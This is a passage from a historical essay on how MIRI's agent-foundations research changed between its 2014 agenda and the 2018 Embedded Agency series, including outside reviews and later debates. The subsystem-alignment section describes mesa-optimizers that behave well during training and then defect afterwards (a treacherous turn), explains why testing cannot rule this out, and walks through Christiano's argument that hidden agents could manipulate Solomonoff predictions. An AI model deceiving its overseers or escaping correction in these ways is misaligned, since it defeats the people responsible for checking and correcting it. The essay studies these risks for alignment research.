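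Ambiguity identification became the first of the 2016 agenda's eight topics, and the agenda also covered utility indifference. Demski and Garrabrant took up neither problem and did little more than define corrigibility, which had been the main aim of a whole part of the 2014 agenda. They say that people don't know what they want, but they treat this as a source of bad proxies. Normative uncertainty was the only one of the fifteen problems that neither program kept in any form.

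Whether the others were dropped depends on what happened to the machine-learning agenda. A commenter in *miri update and fundraising case* described the agenda's premise as pessimistic: very capable AI will arrive soon, and it won't be much better understood than today's deep learning. MIRI had planned to work on the agenda alongside agent foundations from August 2016. By April 2017, MIRI put more weight on short timelines, which should have made the agenda more attractive, but it decided to spend much of the year on new and very preliminary directions that it would keep private, partly to avoid speeding up AI development. It forecast only limited progress in its public work on error tolerance and value specification, the categories in which it placed most research on the machine-learning agenda.

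Progress on the eight topics was slow. Taylor led the work but spent much of the time on other things, including logical induction, and eventually stopped working on the topics. Some concrete results on ambiguity identification looked in hindsight like a dead end. MIRI's researchers had picked the topics because they seemed important and might be solvable, but nobody could say what a mathematical solution to many of them would look like. This had been easier for logical uncertainty, where people could list the properties they wanted in a method and try to prove that it had them.

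In March 2018 MIRI still had a place under "other" for further results on its machine-learning agenda. "Other" was the only category that didn't become a part of Embedded Agency. Low impact, utility indifference and ambiguity identification had moved to the machine-learning agenda two years before Demski and Garrabrant left them out of Embedded Agency, and work on that agenda had largely stalled.

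## Subsystem alignment added as a new topic

None of Soares and Fallenstein's fifteen problems corresponds to subsystem alignment, though they had already named most of the problems in the other three 2018 topics. Demski and Garrabrant approach it through robust delegation. One way to get a faithful successor is to make the original agent more capable. Christiano and two colleagues proposed doing this by simulating a small agent many times in a large tree, so the copies can split a hard problem into parts. But an agent with that much computing power could instead run a brute-force search for a solution, and the search might find something that works against the agent.

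### Subsystems built on purpose

Emmy's money-making subagent would gain by disguising a plan that destroys the world, since she would otherwise reject it. But an agent may need subagents, because splitting a task into subgoals can be the only efficient way to do it. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that builds houses and creates a subsystem for stairs. The subsystem should care about stairs only as parts of houses. But if it understood everything about houses, it would be a second house-builder, and the agent would have saved no work.

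The subsystem therefore needs a pointer to the main goal, much as a successor needs a pointer to human values. A successor can try to learn those values because it is more capable than the people it serves, but a subsystem has to be smaller than the agent it serves, so it can't represent the whole goal. If the agent just rewards it for stairs that look good, the subsystem gains by convincing the agent that the stairs are good, whether or not they are.

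The relative strength of an agent's parts matters too. Suppose one part forms beliefs, and another chooses actions and uses those beliefs to judge its own success. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, deceiving the first may be easier than succeeding. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this design isn't realistic, but they use it to explain what Garrabrant calls robustness to relative scale. A design has this property if it doesn't depend on its parts being about equally powerful. Generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces imitations and another tries to detect them, lack this property. Training can fail if either network gets too far ahead, because the other then has nothing to learn from.

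Garrabrant also wants designs that still behave well when the whole system becomes stronger, and that fail safely when it becomes weaker. For example, a system might be safe if it learned human values exactly, but become more dangerous as its approximation of them got worse.

Demski and Garrabrant think that subsystems that people design entirely, or that an AI creates deliberately, might not be very hard to align. Anyone who could delegate safely to a successor could probably delegate safely to a subsystem too, so this part of the topic largely depends on robust delegation. The new difficulty begins when nobody knows how to divide the problem further and only trial and error is left.

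### Optimizers found by search

Programmers find it easier to write a program that searches for a good translation system than to write a good translation system. If the problem is hard enough and the search is powerful enough, the search may find a solution that itself searches for ways to achieve something. Demski and Garrabrant call the original search the base optimizer and the one it finds a mesa-optimizer, because "mesa" is the opposite of "meta."

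In their example, the base optimizer's goal is to get pizza, and the mesa-optimizer's goal is to knead dough and chop ingredients. The search keeps the mesa-optimizer because these activities led to pizza in every case it checked. In a kitchen with no oven, the mesa-optimizer might keep kneading even though this would no longer lead to pizza. The two goals will usually differ because a mesa-optimizer that repeated the whole original search would be useless. It needs a goal that is easier to pursue and that worked during training.

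Designers can therefore fail by giving the base optimizer the wrong goal, or by giving it the right goal and getting a mesa-optimizer with a different one. Solving value specification would prevent only the first failure.

A capable mesa-optimizer might also realize that it is in training. It could then do well on the base objective just to survive, while watching for signs that training had ended. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that designers could solve the problem by repeatedly staging a false end of training to see what happens. Machine learning usually ensures good performance on average, and a single failure at the worst possible moment hardly changes the average. If designers told the system which moments matter most, it would also learn when to stop pursuing the base objective.

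They use a toy problem to show how little testing can prove. Suppose someone needs a program that prints only 1s, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and nobody can understand the code. Let $W_p$ be the time at which program $p$ first prints a 0, or infinity if it never does. For programs of length $L$, the longest finite wait is

$$B(L)=\max\{\,W_p : p\text{ has length }L,\ W_p<\infty\,\}.$$

An observer can be sure that a program will never print a 0 only after watching it for that long. But $B$ is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. The average wait has no computable upper bound either. Even if just one of the $2^L$ programs runs that long before printing a 0, the average is at least $B(L)/2^L$. Multiplying a computable bound on the average by $2^L$ would therefore give a computable bound on $B(L)$, which is impossible. Allowing only fast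 programs doesn't help much, since a slightly longer program can run far longer before printing a 0.

This argument covers arbitrary programs and observers who see only their output. It doesn't show that a search will often find a treacherous program, and someone who could read the code would find the toy problem easy, so Demski and Garrabrant list transparency as part of subsystem alignment. Their evidence that mesa-optimizers are possible comes from evolution, which can be thought of as a search for reproductive fitness. It produced people, who want many other things and sometimes manipulate evolution for their own purposes.

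### Ancestors in the 2014 agenda

Soares and Fallenstein had also used evolution as an example, pointing out that people use contraceptives, but they were discussing value specification. For subsystem alignment, the example matters because a search for one thing produced agents that want another. This could happen even if the designers had specified the right goal.

The evolved oscillator also illustrates only part of the problem. The makeshift radio was an unexpected solution, but it wasn't optimizing for anything itself. It couldn't detect the end of a test or behave differently afterwards.

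The agenda mentions subagents once, in its part on error tolerance, where Soares and Fallenstein warn that a superintelligent system could acquire hardware, change its software and "create subagents," leaving its programmers with little control. The subagents are a threat to the programmers because they might help the system escape correction. Soares and Fallenstein don't discuss the possibility that subagents might turn against the system itself.

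### Reasoners inside a simple program

In "Optimization Daemons" (2015), Yudkowsky pointed out the problem of optimizers that arise within a search. "Daemon" was an earlier name for what Demski and Garrabrant call a mesa-optimizer. In March 2018 MIRI recommended Yudkowsky's text as an introduction to subsystem alignment, along with Christiano's "What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?" (2016). MIRI listed only one central problem for the topic, benign induction, which means making predictions without giving influence to hidden optimizers.

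The universal prior is the set of weights that Solomonoff induction gives to programs before any data arrive. Christiano argued that it is malign, because programs containing agents with their own goals could control its predictions. His argument starts from a hypothetical case in which people use the prior to predict what a camera will record, and make important decisions based on the predictions.

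1. An honest program for the camera's data has to simulate a universe and then pick out this camera from everything in it. The second part may take many bits.
2. Some very short programs also simulate universes with simple laws. If they run long enough, intelligent life may evolve in some of them. Solomonoff's weights depend only on a program's length, so a long running time costs nothing.
3. The inhabitants could discover that their universe is a simple program. They would then know that its output affects the predictions of anyone elsewhere who uses the universal prior.
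4. They could work out who uses it for important decisions, simulate the data those people see, and arrange for their own universe to output the same data.
5. As long as they predict correctly, no observation counts against their program.
6. When a false prediction would cause people to do something the inhabitants want, they make one.

The inhabitants' advantage comes mainly from the fourth step. They can ignore rocks and the insides of stars and concentrate on data that someone is using to make a decision. Participants in the debate call this the anthropic update.

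Suppose there are $2^{300}$ places in the universe from which a program could read data, and $2^{100}$ of them are sensors used for important decisions. The honest program needs 300 bits to pick out one camera, in addition to the bits for its physics. If the inhabitants divide their efforts equally among the important sensors, targeting each one takes them 100 bits. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu guesses that about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, would be enough to specify a universe based on Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid world, including its starting pattern and a rule for reading its output. A 1% probability that the inhabitants make the attempt adds about 7 bits. Their total is 235 bits, at least 65 fewer than the honest program needs, so they start with at least $2^{65}$ times its weight.

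The result depends on these numbers, which nobody knows how to calculate. Xu allows anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes for the inhabitants' universe. If it took 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits), the honest program would win unless its own physics were almost as long.

Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't rule out such an attack, because it limits the total error but not when the errors happen. If the true program is $\ell$ bits long, the predictor loses at most $\ell$ bits in total. Xu estimates that any program matching the data available at an important decision would be at least a million bytes (8 million bits) long. A prediction that gives the truth a probability of 1/1,024 loses 10 bits, so the theorem by itself would allow 800,000 such mistakes, and a single one at an important decision could be enough for the attack to succeed.

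### Whether the inhabitants could send a message

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then switch without an added instruction that would make it longer. The program's inhabitants choose to deceive, and their choice follows from the laws and starting conditions it already contains. In Bensinger's anvil argument, by contrast, the halting instruction added bits to the program.

A critic raised a harder problem in a discussion with Christiano under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. The inhabitants live on the machine's work tapes, but people see only its output tape. The inhabitants can't find out which instructions write to the output tape, because those instructions have no effect on them. The critic imagines a machine with 80 such instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. A random guess among the $3^{80}$ possibilities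 incurs a penalty of about 127 bits, which intelligence can't reduce.

Christiano answered that the honest program also needs a complicated output rule, because simple rules don't happen to record what a particular camera sees. The inhabitants would be competing only with complicated rules like that one. They could ignore any output they couldn't control and try many others at once, for instance by arranging matter in clumps the size of stars or building a quadrillion cameras. He thought they would reach far more of the possible output rules than a camera built by people who weren't trying to reach any. But he conceded that the camera comes earlier in history, when less is happening, so it might be easier for a rule to pick out.

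The critic wasn't persuaded that inhabitants who knew nothing about the output would find the attempt worthwhile. Christiano's reply shows that their ignorance alone doesn't defeat the argument, since the honest program isn't automatically given access to the camera. But his claim about which outputs are easier to reach is a judgment, and neither he nor the critic derived it from a particular machine.

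Another objection is that no computer can run the universal prior, so inhabitants of a computable universe can't calculate exactly what the prior's users will predict. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* therefore asks whether the inhabitants could understand the prior well enough to control it. A commenter answered that they only need a prediction method more efficient than the search that contains them, and that algorithms for the same task often differ greatly in efficiency.

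Cole Wyeth had long been skeptical of Christiano's argument. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025), he accepts that it has no obvious logical flaw, but he guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice. To have an influence, the inhabitants would have to evolve fairly early, because pointing to a very late time may take many bits. They would also need enormous computing power and a strong desire to influence other universes. Each time an important decision passes without interference, the hypothesis that they would interfere there loses weight.

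### Whether the topic follows from embeddedness

Demski and Garrabrant derive the problem of subsystem alignment from the fact that Emmy is made of parts. But parts can conflict only if at least one of them optimizes for something of its own, which is why a calculator's parts don't pursue conflicting goals.

An agent with limited computing power has a reason to create subsystems that pursue subgoals. If Alexei stayed outside his video game but had a smaller mind, he too would have to split the game into subgoals, and a subsystem for collecting coins might make him lose.

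Emmy's position does make her subsystems harder to check. If Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, he can test a subsystem in every situation that might arise. Demski and Garrabrant point out that to do the same, an embedded agent would need an exact model of the relevant future, which it would have to run repeatedly during training. Emmy can't store such a model, so her subsystems will eventually face situations in which she never tested them. Embeddedness therefore rules out exhaustive testing, the surest protection against the conflict, though the conflict can also arise without embeddedness.

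Christiano's argument is stronger evidence against deriving the topic from embeddedness. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't need to split up its work, but it still gives weight to programs that contain optimizers, because it considers every program. Searching a rich enough set of possibilities therefore creates the danger whether or not the searcher is embedded in its environment.

Wyeth nevertheless sees a connection with embeddedness, arguing that Solomonoff's predictor is vulnerable partly because it doesn't expect to be running on a computer. It treats data from a robot's camera as no more likely than data from the inside of a star, so an honest program has to use bits to specify that the data come from a robot. The inhabitants of the simple universe are interested only in decision makers, so their program needs far fewer bits for this. On his account, an agent that knew it was part of the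 world would be harder to attack.

Jessica Taylor had considered this remedy by mid-2017 in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. She imagined people using a predictor to learn in advance what someone in a sealed room would say after thinking for a year. A naturalized version of Solomonoff induction might take into account that a predictor is receiving the data, which would remove the inhabitants' special advantage. But aliens in the same universe could attack it differently, by building many copies of the predictor and feeding them the same early data followed by a manipulative message. Most predictors that had seen those data would belong to the aliens, so a predictor that reasoned about which copy it might be would expect the message.

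The people's predictor could try to rule out simulations, but the aliens could build physical planets that looked like Earth. Taylor considered giving more weight to predictors whose decisions affect more of the universe. That would require knowing which parts of the universe matter before doing any induction, and the aliens could exploit a mistake. She also doubted that penalizing long computations would work, because a program could reason briefly about the aliens without simulating them. A commenter suggested letting the agent refer to its own source code with little penalty, so that the correct hypothesis would at least have a weight similar to the malign ones. The agent would still need a way to act safely while uncertain between them.

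Naturalized induction might therefore prevent one attack and allow another. This connects subsystem alignment with embedded world-models. Demski and Garrabrant connect the two differently, by saying that Emmy is made of parts.

Evan Hubinger and four coauthors, including Garrabrant, continued the topic in "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2019). The current text of Embedded Agency refers readers to that paper for a detailed account of mesa-optimizers. The paper examines the problem in machine learning, where programmers already use searches to find systems they couldn't write themselves.

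## What the research was for, and what its authors said had changed

Researchers can keep the same list of problems while changing their reasons for working on them. Those reasons affect which problems they add, what they accept as a solution and which criticisms they have to answer.

### Chess before there were chess programs

Soares and Fallenstein limited the 2014 agenda to problems that were tractable, uncrowded, focused and unsafe to delegate to machines. Tractable problems were concrete enough for people to make progress on at the time. Most alignment work wasn't, because nobody had a working design for a smarter-than-human system. Uncrowded problems were ones that few people studied and that ordinary AI research might never solve. Solving a focused problem would specifically help people align a system, rather than just make systems more intelligent. Soares and Fallenstein worried that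 developers might build powerful systems long before they had the tools to use them safely.

MIRI needed a test for which problems could be delegated to machines because a system capable of research could do much of the remaining work itself. An automated engineer with poor eyesight could still contribute to computer vision, and almost any goal would give it a reason to see better. But if people with no theory of probability asked a machine to find "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims," they would have trouble telling whether it was working on the right question.

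The agenda's argument for doing theory first is an analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that seemed to play the game. He reasoned that each step in Charles Babbage's calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no position on a chessboard forces the next move. He concluded that no mere mechanism could play chess. (He was right about the Turk, which had a person inside.)

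In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution to chess using concepts that Poe lacked. A player draws a tree of every legal move and reply until each line ends in a win, a loss or a draw, then works backward, keeping the best result at their own turns and the worst at the opponent's. If each player had thirty legal moves at every turn, forty moves by each side would give $30^{80}$ lines, or about $10^{118}$, so nobody could build the tree. But the tree defines what a good move is, so a programmer who stops the search after a few moves and estimates who is ahead knows what that estimate should approximate.

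Soares and Fallenstein wanted to give general intelligence foundations of this kind. They thought that trusting a system requires understanding exactly what problem it is meant to solve and why that particular system should solve it. People can't explain why a system works before it exists, but they can work out what problem it should solve. Soares and Fallenstein therefore never promised a theory that engineers could run. They valued Shannon's tree for its concepts, and said that it didn't immediately give a practical solution.

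### Deconfusion

MIRI described its purpose in different words in November 2018, the month Demski and Garrabrant finished their series. Nate Soares (2018) signed *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, parts of which were written by several MIRI staff members. He wrote that the point of studying embedded agency was to resolve confusions about ideas such as alignment, so that future developers would have "an unobstructed view of the problem," rather than to find solutions that would directly tell anyone how to build aligned systems. He referred to a story by Yudkowsky in which people try to land on the Moon before anyone has invented calculus or Newtonian mechanics.

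Soares calls this work deconfusion, which means making it possible to think about a topic without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense." His example is infinity. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, subtracting infinity from both sides seems to leave 8 equal to 0. Soares writes that this sort of thing confused him at ten, as it had the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

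He also gives an example from AI that still confuses him. Nobody needs to worry that AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, will take over the world, even if it runs on an enormous computer. Intuitively, this is because it reasons about a Go board and not about the real world, but it is hard to say what reasoning about the real world means. It doesn't require considering hypotheses that literally contain reality, because ancient people reasoned well without any idea that equations could describe the universe. It may require building a small representation of the whole of reality, but then someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such a representation and a chessboard doesn't. In the terms of Embedded Agency, Soares is asking what separates Alexei from Emmy.

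Poe was confused in the same sense. He had a sophisticated argument about chess machines but lacked the concept he needed to see where it failed. So Soares and Fallenstein were already arguing for deconfusion in 2014, though they didn't use the word. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2016, in a passage that Rice and Manheim reprinted in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022). He expected most of the benefit to come from "posing understandable problems crisply enough so that people can see they are open."

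The standard for success became looser. A reader could check, for instance, whether a solution to naturalized induction supplied the definitions the 2014 agenda asked for, but it is harder to check whether people are less confused. Soares admits that, for the moment, outsiders have to judge this "mostly via abstract arguments," with little support from demonstrations.

### Curiosity

Demski and Garrabrant's closing post, *Embedded Curiosities*, moves further from the agenda's way of arguing. They say they have presented their problems as an intellectual puzzle, "not as an instrumental strategy" for preventing AI disasters. Researchers had usually justified such work by pointing to the dangers of AI, which tempts readers to assume that each problem would directly cause a particular accident. Demski and Garrabrant mostly don't have such accidents in mind. They don't imagine a future system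 causing harm because it is "too Bayesian," and they don't expect anyone to write one in second-order logic.

Demski and Garrabrant worry that today's basic concepts of agency are wrong, because they stop working when the agent is part of its world. Developers who relied on these concepts while building powerful optimizers would be in a bad position. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that people would correct the concepts just by making systems more capable, since evolution produced human brains through a brute-force search that involved no understanding.

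"Embedded Agency" says that curiosity "isn't the ultimate reason" for its choice of problems, and that most people working on updateless decision theory or subsystem alignment want to be able to trust future AI systems. It still considers curiosity useful, because curious people go back and check shaky premises that someone focused only on practical impact might build on to reach a conclusion sooner.

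In a 2017 discussion quoted by Rice and Manheim, Soares had already said that work on the problems of highly reliable agent design should help "in a gestalt way" with many kinds of failure, rather than through direct links between particular problems and particular failures. For example, he said that understanding counterfactual reasoning better would help people understand the first generally intelligent systems, which would make it easier to deal with deception, unstable goals and other problems.

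The afterword leaves out one safeguard from 2014, the requirement that a problem be focused on alignment. A puzzle belongs in Embedded Agency if familiar concepts fail there. An account of how an agent models a world larger than itself might help people build more capable systems as much as safer ones. Rice and Manheim report that Wei Dai raised this objection to such research several times and cited it as a reason he stopped working on decision theory. Curiosity about these puzzles does not answer his objection. MIRI responded to the danger by keeping its research private by default, but it could have adopted that policy under the old headings too.

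### Open Philanthropy's review

Most of the outside criticism came in 2016 and 2017, before the new framing. In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed five results that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy, with help from four technical advisors, including Christiano. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The staff and advisors then spent a day discussing their impressions.

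Open Philanthropy's reviewers concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress. They found the work technically nontrivial but mostly unimpressive, and compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which one reviewer called technically impressive. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI \$500,000, after considering \$1.5 million a year for two years.

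The sample was narrow. Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty and the other concerned reasoning about similar reasoners, so the reviewers saw nothing on decision theory or naturalized induction. Open Philanthropy had also asked for work by newer staff. No external reviewer assessed one of the five, logical induction, because MIRI hadn't yet written it up.

Logical induction partly answered the complaint about MIRI's output, which a change of framing could not have done. Open Philanthropy later received a very positive review of the work from a machine-learning researcher regarded as outstanding in the field, and in 2017 it granted MIRI \$3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) still explains the grant cautiously. The advisors' arguments left Open Philanthropy skeptical on balance, but it now had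 a stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable."

The advisors also strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if people developed transformative AI within twenty years through deep learning. Garrabrant conceded much of this in the comments on *Embedded Agents*, where he wrote that agent foundations work is more likely to be helpful if there is a lot of time left. He also thought such work would survive large changes in the field better than research tied to current methods.

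### The argument Taylor wrote down

In early 2017 Jessica Taylor wrote up the key motivations for highly reliable agent design, as MIRI's *February 2017 newsletter* (2017) reported. She distinguished top-level reasoning from subsystem reasoning in AI systems. Top-level reasoning is what the designers understand, such as AlphaGo's tree search and self-play training. This process produces subsystem reasoning, which the designers don't understand, such as whatever AlphaGo's neural network does to evaluate a move. Taylor was concerned with reasoning that predicts consequences well enough to make plans lasting months or years.

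1. The first AI systems able to change the world's course decisively will reason well about consequences.
2. If AI development continues as usual, designers won't know how to put such reasoning at the top level.
3. It will therefore take place in subsystems.
4. A planner that arises in a subsystem will probably come with a more or less random goal.
5. These systems will therefore pursue goals that people don't share, with catastrophic results.

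Highly reliable agent design was meant to make the second step false. If good reasoning has a simple core, researchers might find it and developers could build it in openly. Taylor noted that nobody had made a clean argument that studying decision theory and MIRI's other topics was the right way to look for this core. Researchers could instead study how to train systems that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. She thought MIRI had chosen its topics mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for.

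Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had led to her post, was most skeptical of the first step. He expected the first decisive systems to plan only within certain domains, just as AlphaGo predicts the results of moves but does not model the physical world. Soares defended the conclusion on slightly different grounds. He didn't think anyone had to understand good reasoning to build a very capable system, and said he would be less worried if that understanding were necessary, because builders would then understand what they had built.

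Taylor argues that hidden planners are the main danger and that the agenda's topics are the remedy, but the 2014 agenda doesn't contain this argument. In 2018 the danger got its own heading, subsystem alignment. This partly answers Open Philanthropy's advisors, because training a large network is the sort of search that might produce a hidden planner. But subsystem alignment can be relevant to deep learning even if the program's other topics aren't. The new heading doesn't show, for example, that a theory of counterfactuals would help anyone find or prevent such a planner.

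### Dewey's doubts

In an assessment published in 2017, Dewey agreed with MIRI that AIXI, Solomonoff induction and causal decision theory were unsatisfying accounts of how an AI system should reason, in most or all of the ways MIRI thought. He also found the case for basic science appealing. But he put the chance that highly reliable agent design would significantly help at about 20%, assuming it reached maturity and people did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other research.

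Dewey understood the aim as a complete, axiomatic description of good reasoning. He knew of no case where anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. Applying one might take too much computation, or the description might use the wrong concepts. A neural network that predicts its next input could in theory be described as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but that might not help explain how the network fails.

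Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using. He preferred the examples of Bayes, Shannon and Turing, whose theories gave people tools for thinking about practical systems. Deconfusion has the same advantage as a reply to Dewey, because the computation a theory would need doesn't matter if nobody intends to run it. It doesn't answer Dewey's point about concepts, though. Developers could have a perfectly clear idea of an ideal embedded agent and still find that it didn't help them understand the system they had trained.

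Dewey also saw more promise in training a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. Following Christiano, he argued that the system wouldn't need a perfect model of people, since even a vague one would show that they don't want to be killed. And if a lack of basic theory did cause unforeseen failures, he expected some to show up early enough for researchers to notice.

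Demski and Garrabrant avoid this comparison. They praise alignment research with more direct applications and say their puzzles are a different kind of thing. Soares, however, writes that even major progress on making current systems more robust would leave a generally intelligent successor "too opaque to align in practice." He presents this as MIRI's impression and gives no detailed argument for it, so Dewey had no particular reason to change his estimate.

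### Four reasons for one kind of research

By 2022, people had given so many reasons for and against highly reliable agent design that Rice and Manheim set out to separate them, and they found four cases.

The most modest case, incidental utility, is only that the research produces something useful for safety. Dai, for example, thought decision theory could help people understand how AI systems with flawed decision procedures might fail. The deconfusion case is that people can't hope to align advanced AI while they are confused about agency. The other two cases are versions of the deconfusion case that require a precise theory. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it can support at least two further levels of theory, and imprecise if it can support at most one. They suggest economics as an example of a precise theory, to the extent that economists did get from individual preferences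 to markets and from markets to inflation.

The two precise cases differ in which systems the theory has to cover. Let $P(x)$ mean that people can understand and predict, to their satisfaction, how an advanced AI system $x$ will act. The claims are then

$$\text{precise specification: }\exists x\,P(x)\qquad\qquad\text{prediction: }\forall x\,P(x).$$

A theory used for precise specification only has to be good enough for researchers to build one system they understand, whereas a theory used for prediction has to work for any system, including an opaque network that somebody else trained. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for the research as a way to predict systems' behavior, although John Wentworth, an ally of the approach, did. Demski, who first distinguished the two uses, expected that people would eventually "be able to build agents from the ground up."

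Critics had mostly attacked the idea of a precise theory. Christiano thought the details of good reasoning might be messy, leaving no elegant theory to find. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, argued that MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise to build on. In 2018 Demski wrote that he didn't believe there was "a true rationality out there in the world," and that safety work seemed fairly hopeless while people were still so confused, a position that no longer required him to refute Christiano.

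Shah's second objection, however, applies directly to deconfusion. He thinks an imprecise theory isn't enough, because too many steps separate it from a finished AI system. Soares's historical examples don't show that clearer ideas would be enough without a precise theory, because in each case deconfusion ended in one. Mathematicians stopped being confused about infinity when they had exact definitions. Michael Faraday had strong intuitions about electromagnetism and hundreds of pages of notes, but Soares says the field began to develop quickly only after James Clerk Maxwell had put them into a few equations.

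Rice and Manheim also conclude that the research is a top priority only if AI safety matters, safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the three stronger cases holds. Dewey doubted the second condition, and it could be false even if everything Demski and Garrabrant say in Embedded Agency is right.

### What the participants said

MIRI's staff mostly described the change as small. Bensinger distinguished two uses of "agent foundations." The first is work on the original agenda, which emphasized highly reliable agent design and approached corrigibility and value learning from that point of view. The second is work on the confusions discussed in Embedded Agency, which he called mostly the same as the original agenda plus subsystem alignment. He added that "agency foundations" might have been a better name, because people should understand agency even if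 they don't build their first advanced systems as agents in every sense.

Soares made the two programs sound even closer. In his November 2018 post, he wrote that understanding embedded agency had been one of MIRI's main priorities since it published the 2014 agenda. His summary of that work covers all four of the 2018 topics, including subsystem alignment, so he was describing the earlier work in terms that better fit the later program. In 2021, Bensinger similarly told Rice and Manheim that the problems of highly reliable agent design share the theme of an agent embedded in its environment, although only some of the 2014 problems were about that.

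Garrabrant was the commenter who had called the new text a refactoring. Under *Embedded Agents*, he explained that the old and new lists agreed because people had found all the problems by looking for mysteries related to AI. He compared most other alignment research to engineering, in which people make a plan for aligning AI, look for faults in it and try to fix them. He compared agent foundations to science, and said his group tries to "build up a mountain of understanding" until the problem looks easier.

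Garrabrant gave Evan Hubinger a puzzle about steering simple robots through an arbitrary maze, and Hubinger later described how their approaches differed. Hubinger proposed solutions and looked for counterexamples. Garrabrant's method was to prove everything he could about the robots until he found that he had proved a solution. Garrabrant quoted the story, although he didn't think it quite conveyed his approach.

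When a reader asked Garrabrant what the other large parts of the alignment problem were, he answered, "That is what I am trying to figure out." Soares and Fallenstein had answered the same question on the first page of their agenda by naming three challenges. Garrabrant, however, was trying not to say anything that readers might take as an official statement of MIRI's priorities.

His answer is a good starting point for arguing that the framing changed the questions. The 2014 problems were steps toward meeting the three challenges. The 2018 list came from looking for places where the concept of an agent fails, which didn't require knowing in advance how alignment divides into parts. The same term could therefore describe different research tasks, as "naturalized induction" did in the two texts.

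The claim that the problems share a cause also affects how much progress to expect from research. One outside observer described Embedded Agency as a "grab bag of anomalies" that tend to involve embeddedness. On this reading, a single deep insight into embedded reasoning might remove several obstacles at once. The dependencies in the 2014 agenda, by contrast, suggest only an order in which to solve the problems.

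Garrabrant later said, in a discussion with Wentworth, that agent foundations had focused more on reflection in 2014, then shifted toward embeddedness, and then toward abstraction. He also believed that Embedded Agency hadn't mentioned AI before it was edited. But he argued that MIRI's aim had stayed roughly the same across three eras, which he named after Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and himself, even though almost all the people changed. Wentworth agreed that people in each era had some general theory of agency in mind, but denied that finding one had been the main goal for most of MIRI's history.

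### After 2018

Garrabrant's next projects don't fit neatly under the four headings. In the 2021 AXRP podcast episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, the host introduces one of them with another chess example. A player's guess about the opponent's next move influences the player's own move, which influences what the opponent does. Garrabrant wanted to represent such dependencies without assuming a concept of belief or agency. A finite factored set describes possibilities as combinations of independent factors. For instance, two coin tosses have four possible outcomes and two factors, one for each toss. The first toss counts as earlier than whether the tosses match, because the first toss depends on only one factor and the match depends on both. The project is relevant to both world-models and decision theory, and it treats time and abstraction as questions in their own right.

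MIRI as an institution moved away from the subject. In 2018 Soares was enthusiastic about a separate, mostly private program that tested ideas by building software, much of it in Haskell. Its goal was to find new foundations for optimization that would be easier to understand than those of current machine learning. He wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon." According to a later account, he and Yudkowsky felt their past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction they wanted to make MIRI's focus. In 2024 MIRI turned to policy, and that year Demski reported the end of its Agent Foundations team.

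The name "agent foundations" has lasted better than the team that used it. As of March 2026, the AI Alignment Forum's page on agent foundations credits Embedded Agency for most of its list of the field's basic confusions, which includes logical uncertainty and worlds too large to consider in full. The page suggests studying abstractions or new theories of imprecise probability such as infra-Bayesianism. Researchers also still use "embedded" as a technical term, as in Wyeth and Hutter's 2025 paper on failures of embeddedness. But not all researchers keep the 2018 picture of an agent. According to a critic, Richard Ngo argued at a conference on agent foundations that an agent is a coalition of cooperating subagents, whereas Demski and Garrabrant had treated subagents mainly as a threat.

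Some researchers in the field also dispute the premise of deconfusion. *We are confused about agency* compares agency to life, which takes many forms and uses many mechanisms, some more puzzling than others. On this view, people have a number of specific confusions about agency rather than a single one, and those who want safe AI should pick the ones that matter for safety. For example, a theory of communication and concepts might help people teach values to machines and understand how those machines work. One critic replied that someone could have said the same to physicists before Einstein, who were confused about space and time and needed to rethink the basic concepts even though they had many equations that made accurate predictions.
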